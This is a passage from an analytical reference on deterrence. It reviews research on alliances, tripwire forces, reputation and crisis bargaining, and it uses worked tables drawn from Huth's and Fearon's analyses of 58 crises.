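| What would the defender lose, leaving aside its promises? | Trade, investments, bases, other interests in the region | Britain depended heavily on Gulf oil |
| What has public commitment added? | Treaties, speeches, deployments | A promise of help less than a week old, with almost no troops |
| What would the challenger gain? | Territory, resources, older claims | Oil and a better coastline, which earlier Iraqi leaders had also wanted |
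| How bad is the status quo for the challenger? | Threats to the regime, a worsening position | Kuwait's independence made the claim harder to pursue later |
| What would a war cost each side? | Forces, distance, other conflicts | A long supply line for Britain, and a war with a major power for Iraq |

Past spending is usually better evidence than speeches, because leaders have reason to exaggerate their interest once a crisis is near. A government that has spent years building bases and oil terminals in a region probably did not do so to impress this challenger. But the challenger can see the bases and terminals too. If it made its threat anyway, it may have doubted that the defender would fight, or it may have thought the prize was worth a war, and the analyst should look for evidence of which.

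The estimate of V need not be precise. By the earlier condition, the defender fights if V is greater than (c − r)/π. With a war cost of 30, a 40 per cent chance of winning and no public commitment, the threshold is 75. An analyst who puts the value of the issue somewhere between 80 and 120 can therefore expect the defender to fight. If the range is 50 to 100, the forecast is uncertain, and finding out what the defender has promised in public would help more than narrowing the range, since an audience cost of 15 lowers the threshold to 37.5, below the entire range.

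## Reading alliances and forward troops

An alliance treaty is the most formal promise a defender can make to a protégé, and stationing troops on the protégé's soil should make that promise harder to break. Yet in the 58 crises, deterrence succeeded slightly less often for allied protégés than for others, perhaps because alliances had already deterred the less determined challengers. If so, alliances prevented some crises from starting, and researchers can detect that benefit only by also studying periods without crises.

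### Whether alliances prevent disputes

Researchers usually list every pair of states in every year and record whether one started a militarized dispute with the other. Each pair appears twice, once with each state as the potential challenger. They then use a logit or probit model to estimate whether disputes were rarer when the potential target had allies, controlling for factors such as distance and relative strength.

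Leeds (2003) argued in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* that a treaty affects a challenger's decision by indicating who is likely to join a war, so treaties that promise different things should have different effects. In data from 1816 to 1944, challengers were less likely to start a dispute when the target had an ally pledged to defend it. They were more likely to start one when another state had promised to help them attack or to stay neutral. A study that put all these treaties in one category would therefore mix opposite effects.

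Leeds and Jesse Johnson later examined defence pacts up to 2001. A Rice University press release, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), reports that countries that joined them were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second finding matters because critics worry that protection makes a state reckless. Leeds applied both results to Georgia and said that a NATO commitment should make war with Russia less likely. But Russian troops were already on territory Georgia claimed, so an average over two centuries is limited guidance for its case.

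Johnson and Leeds left out secret pacts and any pact that would not apply against the challenger in question, according to *Alliances and War*, a recent textbook chapter. If only one side had promised help, they counted the pact only for the state that would receive it. The chapter's own analysis, for 1816 to 2014, is much cruder, since it treats a state as protected if it has a defence pact with anyone except the challenger. It finds no significant relationship between pacts and attacks. The crude measure probably explains much of the difference from Johnson and Leeds's result, because it counts a pact that covers only an attack by Germany as protection against Japan.

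The kind of ally matters as well. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study by Leeds and colleagues in which the right kind of ally made a challenger about 25 per cent less likely to start a dispute. If a hypothetical rival's chance of starting a dispute in any year fell from 1 to 0.75 per cent, the probability of at least one dispute in twenty years would fall from 18 to 14 per cent. This reduction is worth having, but nobody could detect it in the history of a single pair of states.

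### The argument about new alliances

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, instead tested whether signing an alliance treaty deters the other side or, as the "steps to war" theory holds, alarms and provokes it. Their data cover ten-year windows and record whether an alliance formed in year five and how much conflict there was before and after. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary, *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015), new alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars before 1945, but with fewer disputes and no fewer wars after 1945.

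Kuwait in 1961 shows why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Kuwait's independence prompted both Britain's promise and Qasim's claim, but because the promise came six days earlier, it could look like a provocation. States often seek allies because they expect trouble. Suppose disputes would have risen from one to four without a treaty, but rose only to two with it. The comparison would still show disputes doubling. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this problem, but acknowledged that they had not fully solved it and could not infer cause and effect.

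Counting every year a treaty is in force has a different weakness, because it can credit the treaty with peace that would have lasted anyway. For example, the United States has defence pacts with most states in the Western Hemisphere, few of which had much reason to expect an attack from overseas.

In *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied that their finding holds under many of the changes Kenwick and colleagues made. They argued that the one change that makes a real difference may suit a test of steps to war but does not suit a test of deterrence. They also accepted that both theories could be partly right.

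*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* uses a formal model to argue that both teams included cases that cannot distinguish provocation from deterrence, and then re-analyses both sets of data. Alliances seem to deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and to provoke only when they have neither. A plausible reason is that established rivals already know they are rivals, so they mainly learn from a treaty that a war would be larger. Between states with no quarrel, a treaty may be the first sign of hostility.

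Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, addressed the problem of cause and effect by estimating two equations together, starting from Johnson and Leeds's data. One equation predicts whether a state has a relevant defence pact, and the other predicts whether a challenger starts a dispute with it. The model allows unmeasured influences on the two outcomes to be correlated. It also requires a variable that affects the chance of a pact but has no separate effect on the chance of a dispute. Campbell chose infant mortality, reasoning that a government under pressure to spend on public services will look for allies so that it can spend less on defence. In the versions that best predicted disputes in data held back for testing, defence pacts neither deterred disputes nor provoked them.

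This result is less decisive than it sounds. High infant mortality may go with weaknesses that invite attack and that Campbell's controls for income, civil war and military strength miss. The direction of the correction is also puzzling. In Campbell's best-fitting model, unmeasured influences, such as an enemy's intentions, make both an alliance and an attack more likely. Ignoring these influences should make alliances look less effective at deterring attacks than they are, so accounting for them should strengthen the estimated deterrent effect. Instead, the effect disappears. Campbell's explanation is that some states that look threatening never meant to attack, and that their restraint has been wrongly attributed to alliances.

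*Alliances and War* calls the debate unsettled and mentions another attempt in 2025 to resolve it. The evidence that a public defence pact reduces disputes with a known rival is somewhat better than the evidence that it causes them, but the reduction is probably modest. Wars to stop an alliance from forming are rare, perhaps because a treaty can often take effect before a rival can prevent it.

### Nuclear promises and nuclear weapons abroad

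A nuclear power can promise to defend an ally, and it can also station nuclear weapons on the ally's territory. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser compared the two in *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), using data from 1950 to 2000. States with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to become targets of militarized disputes. Stationing nuclear weapons on their soil did not add to this effect.

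Fuhrmann and Sechser interpret the result using Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands when it increases the penalty it would face for breaking its word, as a public treaty does. It sinks costs when it spends money it cannot get back, whatever it does later. In the earlier condition for fighting, πV + r > c, a treaty raises r, the penalty for backing down, but money already spent on bunkers and bombs is not part of the condition. Such spending might still persuade a challenger that the defender cares, since an indifferent government would be less likely to pay for it.

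Nearly all the host countries were already allies, however, and many also had large American or Soviet armies on their soil, so there may have been little left for the weapons to deter. Some deployments were secret, and challengers could not react to weapons they did not know about. The finding therefore gives good reason to expect little from moving nuclear weapons into an allied country, but it is weak evidence that words generally work better than deployments. In the RAND data, violent disputes were about half as likely as usual when heavy ground forces were nearby. Unlike stored nuclear weapons, those forces could help stop an invasion.

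### The tripwire argument

A tripwire is a force too small to stop an attack or slow it much, placed where an attacker would have to fight it. Schelling's example was West Berlin, where about 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, had no hope of holding off the Soviet army. He argued that their deaths would still commit the United States to a wider war because its pride, honour and reputation would be at stake. In the terms used above, a tripwire raises r but barely changes π, the defender's chance of winning.

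It is unclear how much r rises. The United States withdrew from Beirut after losing troops there in 1983, and from Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1993. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, and President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. None of these cases closely resembles an army overrunning a garrison in an allied country, but they show that a government can lose troops without widening a war.

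Survey evidence is mixed on whether American deaths increase public pressure to intervene. Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more if they had read that 20 Americans died in the initial fighting. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward used several scenarios closer to the tripwire argument, in which troops stationed abroad were killed. These deaths increased support for intervention only in some contexts, only slightly, or not at all. But deterrence depends on how the challenger expects the defender's public to react, which a survey of that public cannot measure.

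Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg surveyed European foreign-policy experts about what reassures an ally and found that a deployment's military capability matters as well as the resolve it shows. Allies and challengers may judge a garrison differently, but both have reason to consider what it could do on the first day of a war.

### When a small force is enough

Even if the deaths of its soldiers would make a defender want to fight, a quick attack can make fighting futile. An attacker that seizes the territory before reinforcements arrive can dig in, and the defender must then accept the loss or fight a much harder war to retake the territory. The table continues the earlier invented example. The issue is worth 50 to the defender, c is the defender's losses from fighting, and the challenger's losses from fighting are 30. The last two columns compare a challenger that values the issue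 at 40 with one that values it at 60.

| Defender's position | π | c | r | πV + r | Defender's response | Challenger at 40 | Challenger at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No troops on the spot | 0.4 | 30 | 0 | 20 | Gives way | Attacks | Attacks |
| Small force, reinforcements arrive in time | 0.4 | 30 | 15 | 35 | Fights | Holds off | Attacks |
| Small force, territory falls first | 0.2 | 45 | 15 | 25 | Gives way | Attacks | Attacks |
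| Force large enough to hold | 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 45 | Fights | Holds off | Holds off |

The small force works only in the second row, and only against the challenger that would rather hold off than fight. In the third row the garrison raises r as Schelling supposed, but the defender still gives way. The more determined challenger attacks in the second row even though it knows the defender will fight, because it still has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and only a force that changes those odds stops it.

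The Korean War is the best-documented case for this view. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South in March 1949, Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, plus a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, the North Koreans thought 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950, Stalin agreed to an invasion after Kim assured him that it would be over within days. He insisted on speed so that the Americans would not have time to organize strong resistance.

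Stalin clearly cared about the number of troops, but the withdrawal may have changed his view of American resolve as well as American strength. The Communists had also won in China in the meantime. Korea therefore shows that a few hundred soldiers can fail to deter an attack, but not how much of the earlier deterrence came from the fighting strength of 20,000. The United States also had not openly threatened to defend South Korea.

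Germany's plans for 1914 are also evidence against relying on a token force. Its generals expected Britain to enter the war eventually, but too late to save Belgium or France. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the original plan, wrote in 1912 that the march through Belgium would be very difficult if the English army was there. A few hundred British soldiers at Liège would only have confirmed the generals' belief that Britain would fight. Such a force might have had more effect on Chancellor Bethmann, who began urging restraint on Vienna after Britain's late warning. Whether a tripwire works can thus depend on whether generals or civilians have the final say on the other side.

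West Berlin no longer looks like clear evidence for Schelling. Records of Soviet and East German discussions contain no plan to invade the city, even as a contingency. In 1961 the two governments debated how to close the border and whether the West would respond with force. Believers in tripwires can reply that nobody plans an attack that is obviously too dangerous. That may be right, but then the lack of plans doesn't show whether the garrison deterred an invasion or neither government wanted to invade in the first place.

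Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, defends small forces, arguing that killing a defender's soldiers inflames nationalism in the defender's country and that every government understands this. But Slack holds that the tripwire deters a conventional war only if the defender can send enough further troops to deny the attacker its goal or draw it into a long war of attrition. This condition removes much of the disagreement about small forces. In Slack's account, the tripwire in Cyprus failed because Britain, the defender, could not send enough reinforcements to do either.

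Slack also finds that a tripwire leads some challengers to switch to methods that avoid the troops instead of backing down. The Berlin blockade fits this pattern because it pressured the city without an attack on the garrison. A larger garrison might not have helped, because the extra soldiers would also have needed food.

A small force therefore makes most sense when the challenger doubts the defender's will but does not want a war, the attack would have to go through the troops, and help can arrive before the territory falls. It is a poor choice against a challenger that expects resistance and is counting on speed. The Baltic states are a hard case. In 2016 NATO agreed to station a battle group of about 1,200 soldiers in each of the three Baltic states and Poland, but in a RAND war game that year, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours.

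### What an analyst can infer

Before a crisis, an alliance is a reason to lower the estimated chance of a challenge if the treaty covers this challenger and this territory and the challenger knows about it. The treaty's wording also matters. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, lets each member decide what help to give. Cutting the estimate by about a quarter is a reasonable starting point when the ally is strong and has good reason to keep its promise. A new treaty between states with no recent history of conflict may provoke the other side.

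A challenger that has threatened the ally already knew about the treaty, so the analyst should not lower the estimate again because of it. Asking why the challenger went ahead is more useful. If it doubts that the ally will be defended, reinforcements or a fresh public commitment may still change its mind. If it expects a war and thinks it can win, these steps will help only as much as they reduce its chances of winning.

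Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, found that signs of an unreliable ally invite disputes but also encourage alliance members to make concessions instead of risking war. Czechoslovakia fits this pattern. In 1938 France abandoned it despite their treaty, and it lost the Sudetenland without a fight. An analyst who is asked only about the risk of war could therefore find a weak alliance reassuring, even though the protégé may lose territory without a war.

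For troops already on the protégé's soil, it is most useful to compare how long they and the local army could hold out with how long reinforcements would take to arrive. If they could hold for three days and reinforcements would take ten, the garrison deters mainly through the losses it would suffer. The forecast then depends on whether the challenger believes those losses would bring the defender into a war to retake the territory.

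## Judging the defender's bargaining, past and present

A challenger can guess whether a defender would fight from its behavior in earlier crises and in the current one. Governments care about their record enough to fight for it. President Harry Truman justified intervention in Korea by arguing that doing nothing would encourage attacks elsewhere. In the 58 crises, however, the defender's behavior during the crisis predicts the outcome somewhat better than its record does.

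### The defender's last crisis

Huth and Russett found in 1984 that a defender's firmness in earlier crises made no systematic difference to whether its next deterrent threat worked. Huth revisited the question in 1988 with a more detailed coding. He sorted the defender's conduct into three categories, separately for its last crisis with any opponent and its last crisis with the current challenger.

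| Category | What the defender did last time | What Huth expected in the next crisis | What he found for the same challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic put-down | Bullied the other side into backing down | Failure, because the challenger resents the result and wants to restore its own standing | Failure more likely |
| Diplomatic defeat | Retreated under pressure and conceded the critical issues to avoid a fight | Failure, because the challenger discounts the new threat | Failure more likely |
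| Stalemate | Bargained firmly but flexibly, without resolving the dispute | Success | No clear effect |

Huth also expected a challenger to learn more from its own crises with the defender than from other states' crises. The political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that the events leaders experience firsthand influence them most. The results fit this expectation, since the defender's conduct towards other states made no detectable difference.

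Fearon noticed that the coding gives a defender 0 for "diplomatic defeat" both when it behaved differently in its last crisis with this challenger and when the two had never had a crisis. In 18 of the 58 cases there was no earlier crisis, so the defender scores 0 in all three categories. When the equation includes all three, each coefficient therefore compares one kind of earlier crisis with no earlier crisis, rather than bad conduct with good.

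The next table uses Fearon's coefficients for this version. It assumes that the two sides have equal forces and that the defender does not match the challenger's military moves or use firm-but-flexible bargaining in the new crisis.

| Last crisis with the same challenger | Coefficient (standard error) | Estimated chance of success now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 by construction | 58% |
| Stalemate | −1.21 (1.09) | 29% |
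| Diplomatic put-down | −2.32 (1.12) | 12% |
| Diplomatic defeat | −3.01 (1.44) | 6% |

All three kinds of earlier crisis lower the estimate, even the stalemates that Huth expected to help. Fearon tested whether the three coefficients differ and found that, if all three kinds had the same effect, differences this large would turn up about one time in three. The data therefore give no firm evidence that the defender's style mattered.

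Whether there was an earlier crisis does seem to matter. Deterrence succeeded in 16 of the 18 crises without one (89 per cent) and in 18 of the 40 with one (45 per cent). Fearon's article gives 18 as the number of failures among the 40, but it must be the number of successes, because the collection has 24 failures in total. When Fearon replaced the three categories with a single variable for any earlier crisis, its coefficient was −1.91 with a standard error of 0.97. By this estimate, an earlier crisis divides the odds of success by about seven, with a 95 per cent interval from almost no effect to a factor of about 45.

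Fearon explains this as a selection effect. The states least willing to fight stay out of crises, so a crisis shows that both sides care about at least one issue between them. Even a defender that eventually backed down was more willing to resist than one that never responded to the challenge. The challenger therefore expects resistance the next time, and if it threatens anyway, it is probably determined.

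A simpler explanation is that some disputes are hard to settle and keep producing crises. Turkey challenged Greece over Cyprus in 1967 and again in 1974, and Greek deterrence failed both times. The dispute over the island can explain why there were two crises, without a theory of what Turkish leaders had learned about Greece.

The order of the coefficients also fits poorly with Fearon's argument. A defender that gave way last time should look weaker than one that held out for a stalemate, so it should attract more challengers who are only probing and will back off when it resists. Deterrence should then succeed more often after a defeat than after a stalemate, but the estimates show the opposite. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is only a hint that a past defeat itself makes deterrence less likely to succeed.

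Signorino and Tarar tested the same three categories in their model of both sides' choices. They also tested whether the defender had deterred its opponent, fought or given way in its last deterrence crisis with anyone. Only stalemate was statistically significant, so they dropped the other measures. Defenders whose last crisis with the challenger had ended in stalemate were more willing to fight, which supports Fearon's view that a resisted challenge reveals something about the defender's willingness.

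### The dispute over reputation

A reputation for resolve is what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war. Schelling argued that if the United States failed to respond to Soviet probes in one place, the Soviets would try bolder ones elsewhere. Several scholars looked for evidence that leaders reason this way and found little. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from American conduct in peripheral regions. Daryl Press examined European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations in the Cold War, and found no sign that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. In his account, leaders judge credibility by present power and interests.

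Jonathan Mercer reached a similar conclusion from psychology. In his theory, leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances but its firmness to its character. A state can therefore gain a reputation for resolve among its adversaries but cannot easily lose one.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, objected to these scholars that the effect of past conduct should be easier to find in the decision to make a challenge than in what leaders say during the crisis that follows. If a state backs down, others may conclude that it cares little about the issue or would find war very damaging. When a crisis comes, their leaders will talk about the state's weak interests without mentioning the episode that led them to that view, and will concentrate on new information, such as troop movements.

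Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 is one of their examples. Foreign Minister Nicanor Costa Méndez believed that Britain had preferred deals to force ever since Suez in 1956, and he saw its handling of Rhodesia as the latest case. Argentine leaders discussed this record before the invasion. A researcher who read only the papers from the crisis that followed would find the leaders saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight.

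But the Argentine leaders could have chosen other precedents. Huth and Russett code Britain as having successfully deterred Guatemala from attacking Belize, another small colony in the Americas, in 1975 and again in 1977. The case shows that leaders do use the past, but a state can't control which part of its past they use. A government that fights to improve its record may therefore find that its next challenger judges it by a different episode.

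### What happens after a state backs down

For their statistical test, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used the Militarized Interstate Disputes data from 1816 to 2001. For every pair of states in every year, they recorded whether one state started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had fought and achieved its aims. They left out ambiguous outcomes. In 1973, for example, Egypt lost its war with Israel militarily but showed resolve by fighting a stronger opponent. Each reputation measure starts at 1 in the year after the event and falls by 0.1 a year until it reaches zero.

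| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding in the past ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country had been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the rival to which it had yielded | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, for new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
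| No military victory in the past ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

Whether the leader who had yielded was still in power made no detectable difference to the strength of the association.

If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of starting a dispute with a country in a given year, yielding would double that to about 2 per cent, which is still small. But a country with several rivals faces the increase from each of them, so over a decade the added risk could be considerable.

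States may also yield because they are weak or overstretched, and rivals may then challenge them because of that weakness, not because they yielded. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military and economic capability. They also ran a version that in effect compares each pair of states with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between pairs. The association between backing down and being challenged later remained, but this version cannot rule out a temporary weakness, such as a political crisis, that both forced the retreat and attracted the next challenge.

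The figure for territory calls for more caution because a country with a contested border has more opportunities to yield over territory and is also more likely to face a new claim. Some of the fifteenfold difference may therefore come from having such a border rather than from having yielded. The result still suggests that the subject of the dispute matters, because yielding over other issues had no statistically significant effect on territorial challenges.

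### A record of hostility

Crescenzi (2007), in *Reputation and Interstate Conflict*, asked whether states also learn from how a rival treats others. Using all pairs of states from 1817 to 2000, he found that states' behaviour towards third countries significantly affected the likelihood of conflict within a pair. Crescenzi, Kathman and Long (2007), in *Reputation, History, and War*, extended the test to the outbreak of war.

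Their measure assumes that a state learns most from the experience of countries like itself. North Korea can learn more about the United States from American conduct towards Iraq than from American conduct towards China, which is far more powerful, or Canada, whose policies are very different. To calculate B's reputation in the eyes of A, they take each other state C and multiply three numbers:

B's relationship with C × similarity of A's and C's foreign policies × similarity of A's and C's power

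They then average the products over all the other states. Suppose there are only two other states. B has a hostile relationship (−0.6) with one that closely resembles A (0.8 and 0.9), and a mildly friendly relationship (0.2) with one that resembles A less (0.5 and 0.7). The products are −0.43 and 0.07, so the average is −0.18, a somewhat hostile reputation.

In data with 271 outbreaks of war, the coefficient for this score was −12.88 (standard error 1.37), so a fall of 0.05 on the score's scale of −1 to 1 multiplies the estimated risk of war by about 1.9. A hostile history between the two states themselves also raised the risk. Crescenzi and colleagues conclude, against Schelling, that a reputation for violence makes war more likely. A rival may learn a good deal about a state's resolve from such a record, but the record also makes the state's promises of peace hard to believe and strengthens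 hardliners on both sides.

However, the measure records how hostile a state's past relations were and does not distinguish a state that stood firm when attacked from one that attacked its neighbours. The study also counts a war between two states regardless of which one started it. A state with a violent record might seldom face challenges and still fight many wars because it starts them.

The finding is also less certain for crises already under way. When Crescenzi and colleagues modelled the start of disputes and the start of wars together, only the type of government had a significant effect at the war stage. They put little weight on this result because the statistical model is unstable and showed no sign of selection bias. Still, reputation could plausibly affect which disputes begin more than which ones turn into wars.

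### What governments and survey respondents do with a record

Clare and Danilovic directly compared the effects of reputation and interests in deterrence crises from 1895 to 1985. Reputation mattered, but its effect was "indirect at best" and depended on what the state had at stake. This fits the argument that past conduct works by changing what others believe about a state's interests. It also means a poor record should do less harm where the defender's stake is obvious.

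Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, studied when states try to protect their reputations. In more than 200 coercive threats, target states were more willing to give in when they did not expect further challenges. His earlier *Goliath's Curse* uses the same concern to explain why strong states often fail to coerce much weaker ones. A weak state that gives in may invite further demands, and a strong challenger may misjudge how much the weaker state cares about that risk. Both works are evidence that governments act as if reputation matters, but they don't test whether a rival would have treated a concession as a sign of weakness.

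Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a past action by varying it at random between respondents. Danielle Lupton used one in *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* to study how people judge a new leader's resolve. Only the state's reputation and its interest in the issue consistently made a difference among the background facts. Respondents combined these with what the leader later said and did. The experiment helps explain why a new leader would be judged partly on the state's reputation, but its respondents were reading about an imaginary crisis and risked nothing by being wrong.

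Fighting doesn't always improve a reputation either. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, finds that a state can lose its reputation for resolve if it fights but shows signs of war-weariness. The damage can equal or exceed what the state gained by not backing down. This is plausible if resolve includes a willingness to endure losses as well as to start fighting, as the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* defines it. A long, unpopular war may show rivals how much a public will tolerate.

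### Whether the findings fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examined different observers, different past conduct and different decisions. Press studied leaders in the middle of crises, when they had fresh evidence about their opponents. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied the decision to start a dispute, when past conduct makes up more of what leaders know. The rival to which a state yielded seems to draw stronger conclusions from it than other states do. Yielding is also different from having a history of violence, so a state that yields can attract challenges even though violent states get into more wars.

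These distinctions resolve only part of the conflict. Mercer and Press imply that states should not face more challenges after yielding, but they do. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo can explain why crisis documents seldom mention past conduct, but their explanation makes documents a poor test of their argument. The case for reputation therefore rests mainly on statistical associations, in which it is hard to tell a damaged reputation from an underlying weakness.

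The two camps have moved closer together. In a 2016 exchange in the online magazine War on the Rocks, a sceptic accepted that America's past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries, but still rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. Writing in the same magazine, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo pointed to research outside interstate crises, including evidence that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges. In their review article *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler see a step towards consensus that reputation matters, along with a clearer account of when it matters most.

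A defender's retreat is thus a reason to expect more challenges, especially from the same rival over the same kind of issue. It is a much weaker reason to expect the defender's next deterrent threat to fail once a crisis has begun. We cannot tell from the 58 cases whether a past retreat hurts that threat's chances more than an earlier crisis that ended differently.

### Matching the challenger

The defender cannot change its record once a crisis starts, but it can choose how to respond. Huth coded two aspects of the response, each as 1 or 0. In a tit-for-tat military response, the defender's preparations are in proportion to the challenger's. For example, if the challenger calls up reserves, the defender calls up a similar number. A defender that does much more or much less scores 0.

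Firm-but-flexible diplomacy lies between bullying and conciliation. The defender refuses to give up the main issue under threat but is willing to compromise on other points or to negotiate once the threat is gone. A defender scores 0 if it demands a humiliating retreat or gives ground because of the threat.

Huth argues that these policies work because they show resolve while letting the challenger back down without hurting its reputation. The decision rule from the start of this reference shows how that could happen. In the invented figures below, the challenger again values the defender giving way at 60 and a war at −40.

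| Defender's response | Credibility (p) | Value of attacking | Value of backing off | Challenger's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends few troops and hints at concessions | 0.4 | 20 | 0 | Attacks |
| Matches the challenger and offers talks | 0.7 | −10 | −5 | Backs off |
| Masses a larger army and demands a public apology | 0.8 | −20 | −25 | Attacks |

The weak response fails because the challenger doubts that the defender would fight. The overreaction is the most credible of the three responses and makes an attack look worse than matching does, but it makes retreat look even worse. Massing a larger army may also persuade the challenger that it will be attacked whatever it does, which would lower the value of backing off even without an apology.

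Being firm and flexible at once is harder than the table suggests. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) distinguishes between states trying to show that their goals are compatible, to avoid a conflict, and states bargaining under threat, which have an incentive to exaggerate. A firm-but-flexible defender is in both situations, and an offer of talks that reassures one challenger may convince another that the defender wants a way out.

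The 58 crises provide some support for matching. Huth found that reciprocity in diplomacy and military action contributed strongly to success, and Fearon notes that Zeev Maoz reached similar results in 1983 with different data. Fearon's theory also predicts this association, because a challenger learns of the defender's response only after making its threat. Signorino and Tarar found that both kinds of reciprocity were associated with a challenger that valued the status quo more. But they followed Huth in assuming that the policies worked this way and built that assumption into their equations, so their result cannot show whether matching helps by saving the challenger's face or by making resistance more believable.

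### A worked example

Fearon's re-estimate of Huth's equation includes the defender's conduct in both the present crisis and the last one. With equal forces on the spot and equal forces available within months, and without nuclear weapons, the score is

−0.74 + 1.59 × tit-for-tat + 1.85 × firm-but-flexible − 2.12 × past defeat − 1.31 × past put-down

Each variable is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The past variables refer to the last crisis with the same challenger.

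| Defender's conduct | Score | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | −0.74 | 32% |
| Tit-for-tat only | 0.85 | 70% |
| Firm-but-flexible only | 1.11 | 75% |
| Both policies | 2.70 | 94% |
| Past defeat only | −2.86 | 5% |
| Past put-down only | −2.05 | 11% |
| Both policies after a past defeat | 0.58 | 64% |
| Both policies after a past put-down | 1.39 | 80% |

By these estimates, good conduct now more than makes up for a bad record. A defender that gave way last time but now follows both policies is twice as likely to succeed as one that follows neither but has no past defeat or put-down.

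These percentages look more precise than they are. Only the coefficient for firm-but-flexible diplomacy is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and barely so. Tit-for-tat narrowly misses. If it had no effect, an estimate at least that far from zero would still arise about 6 per cent of the time. The same figure is about 10 per cent for a past defeat and 14 per cent for a past put-down. The 95 per cent confidence interval for tit-for-tat runs from slightly reducing the odds of success to multiplying them by 25. For a past defeat, it runs from dividing the odds by about 100 to raising them by half.

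The estimates for the defender's bargaining in the current crisis are fairly stable. In three of Fearon's four equations, the coefficient for tit-for-tat, or matching troop movements, is between 1.56 and 1.59, and the coefficient for firm-but-flexible diplomacy is between 1.38 and 1.97. Both are much larger in the fourth equation, which has too many variables for the number of cases. But after 1945, tit-for-tat has a correlation of only 0.07 with success, compared with 0.44 for firm-but-flexible diplomacy. The evidence for tit-for-tat, like the evidence for the local balance, therefore comes largely from older crises.

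The 94 per cent figure also depends on each policy being as useful alongside the other as on its own. There are too few cases to check this properly. Matching the challenger's troops may also improve the local balance, in which case one decision changes two parts of the equation. A defender that starts with half the challenger's local forces and then matches them fully would raise its chance of success from about 20 to 70 per cent.

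### Coding conduct after the fact

Researchers who code a historical crisis usually know how it ended. The defender's mixture of threats and offers looks firm but flexible if the challenger backed off, but the same mixture can look like bullying or weakness if war followed. Huth and Russett's objection to Lebow and Stein's coding also applies to judgements about bargaining.

A hypothetical example shows how much hindsight could distort the results. Suppose that deterrence succeeds in half of 60 crises and that firm-but-flexible diplomacy makes no difference. In 40 of the crises the defender's policy is clear, and the coder classifies it correctly, as firm but flexible in half of them. The other 20 are ambiguous, with ten successes and ten failures, and the coder, knowing the outcomes, calls the policy firm but flexible in eight of the successes and two of the failures. The coded data will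 then show a success rate of 60 per cent with the policy and 40 per cent without it, which corresponds to a logit coefficient of about 0.8. If the coder called the policy firm but flexible in all ten ambiguous successes and none of the ambiguous failures, the coefficient would be about 1.4.

Hindsight on this scale could produce a large part of Fearon's 1.85, though not all of it. Tit-for-tat should be less vulnerable to hindsight, since troop numbers are better documented than the tone of a negotiation, but the coder still has to know what both sides did. In Kuwait, whether a British brigade was a proportionate response or an overreaction depended on whether Iraqi armour was really moving towards the border, which British intelligence still couldn't confirm six weeks later.

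The challenger's intentions can also determine how the defender's conduct looks. A government planning a surprise attack hides its preparations, so the defender does too little and scores 0 for tit-for-tat. A bluffing government moves its troops openly and slowly, which gives the defender time to match them. Diplomacy has the same problem, because it is much easier to be flexible towards a challenger that is looking for a way out. Even coders who did not know the outcome would record these associations, so the coefficients would still overstate what a defender gains by changing its policy.

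## Estimating the odds for a single crisis

To estimate the odds in a particular crisis, an analyst has to combine the forces, stakes, alliances and bargaining. Fearon's equation adds them up, so a better local balance of forces raises the score by the same amount whether or not the challenger thinks the defender would fight. In the model that Signorino and Tarar fitted to the same 58 crises, the challenger's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do.

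### Why simple addition can mislead

A challenger multiplies the value of war by the chance that the defender will resist, so a fact about the defender affects some challengers more than others. An ordinary logit contains no such products. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) show in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models* that omitting these products is equivalent to leaving out relevant variables, and that collecting more cases doesn't fix the problem.

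One simulation generated 2,000 sets of 2,000 confrontations in which the defender's value for war affected the challenger's choice. An ordinary logit estimated that effect as zero on average. In a version with more extreme values, its estimated chance of an attack was wrong in places by more than 40 percentage points.

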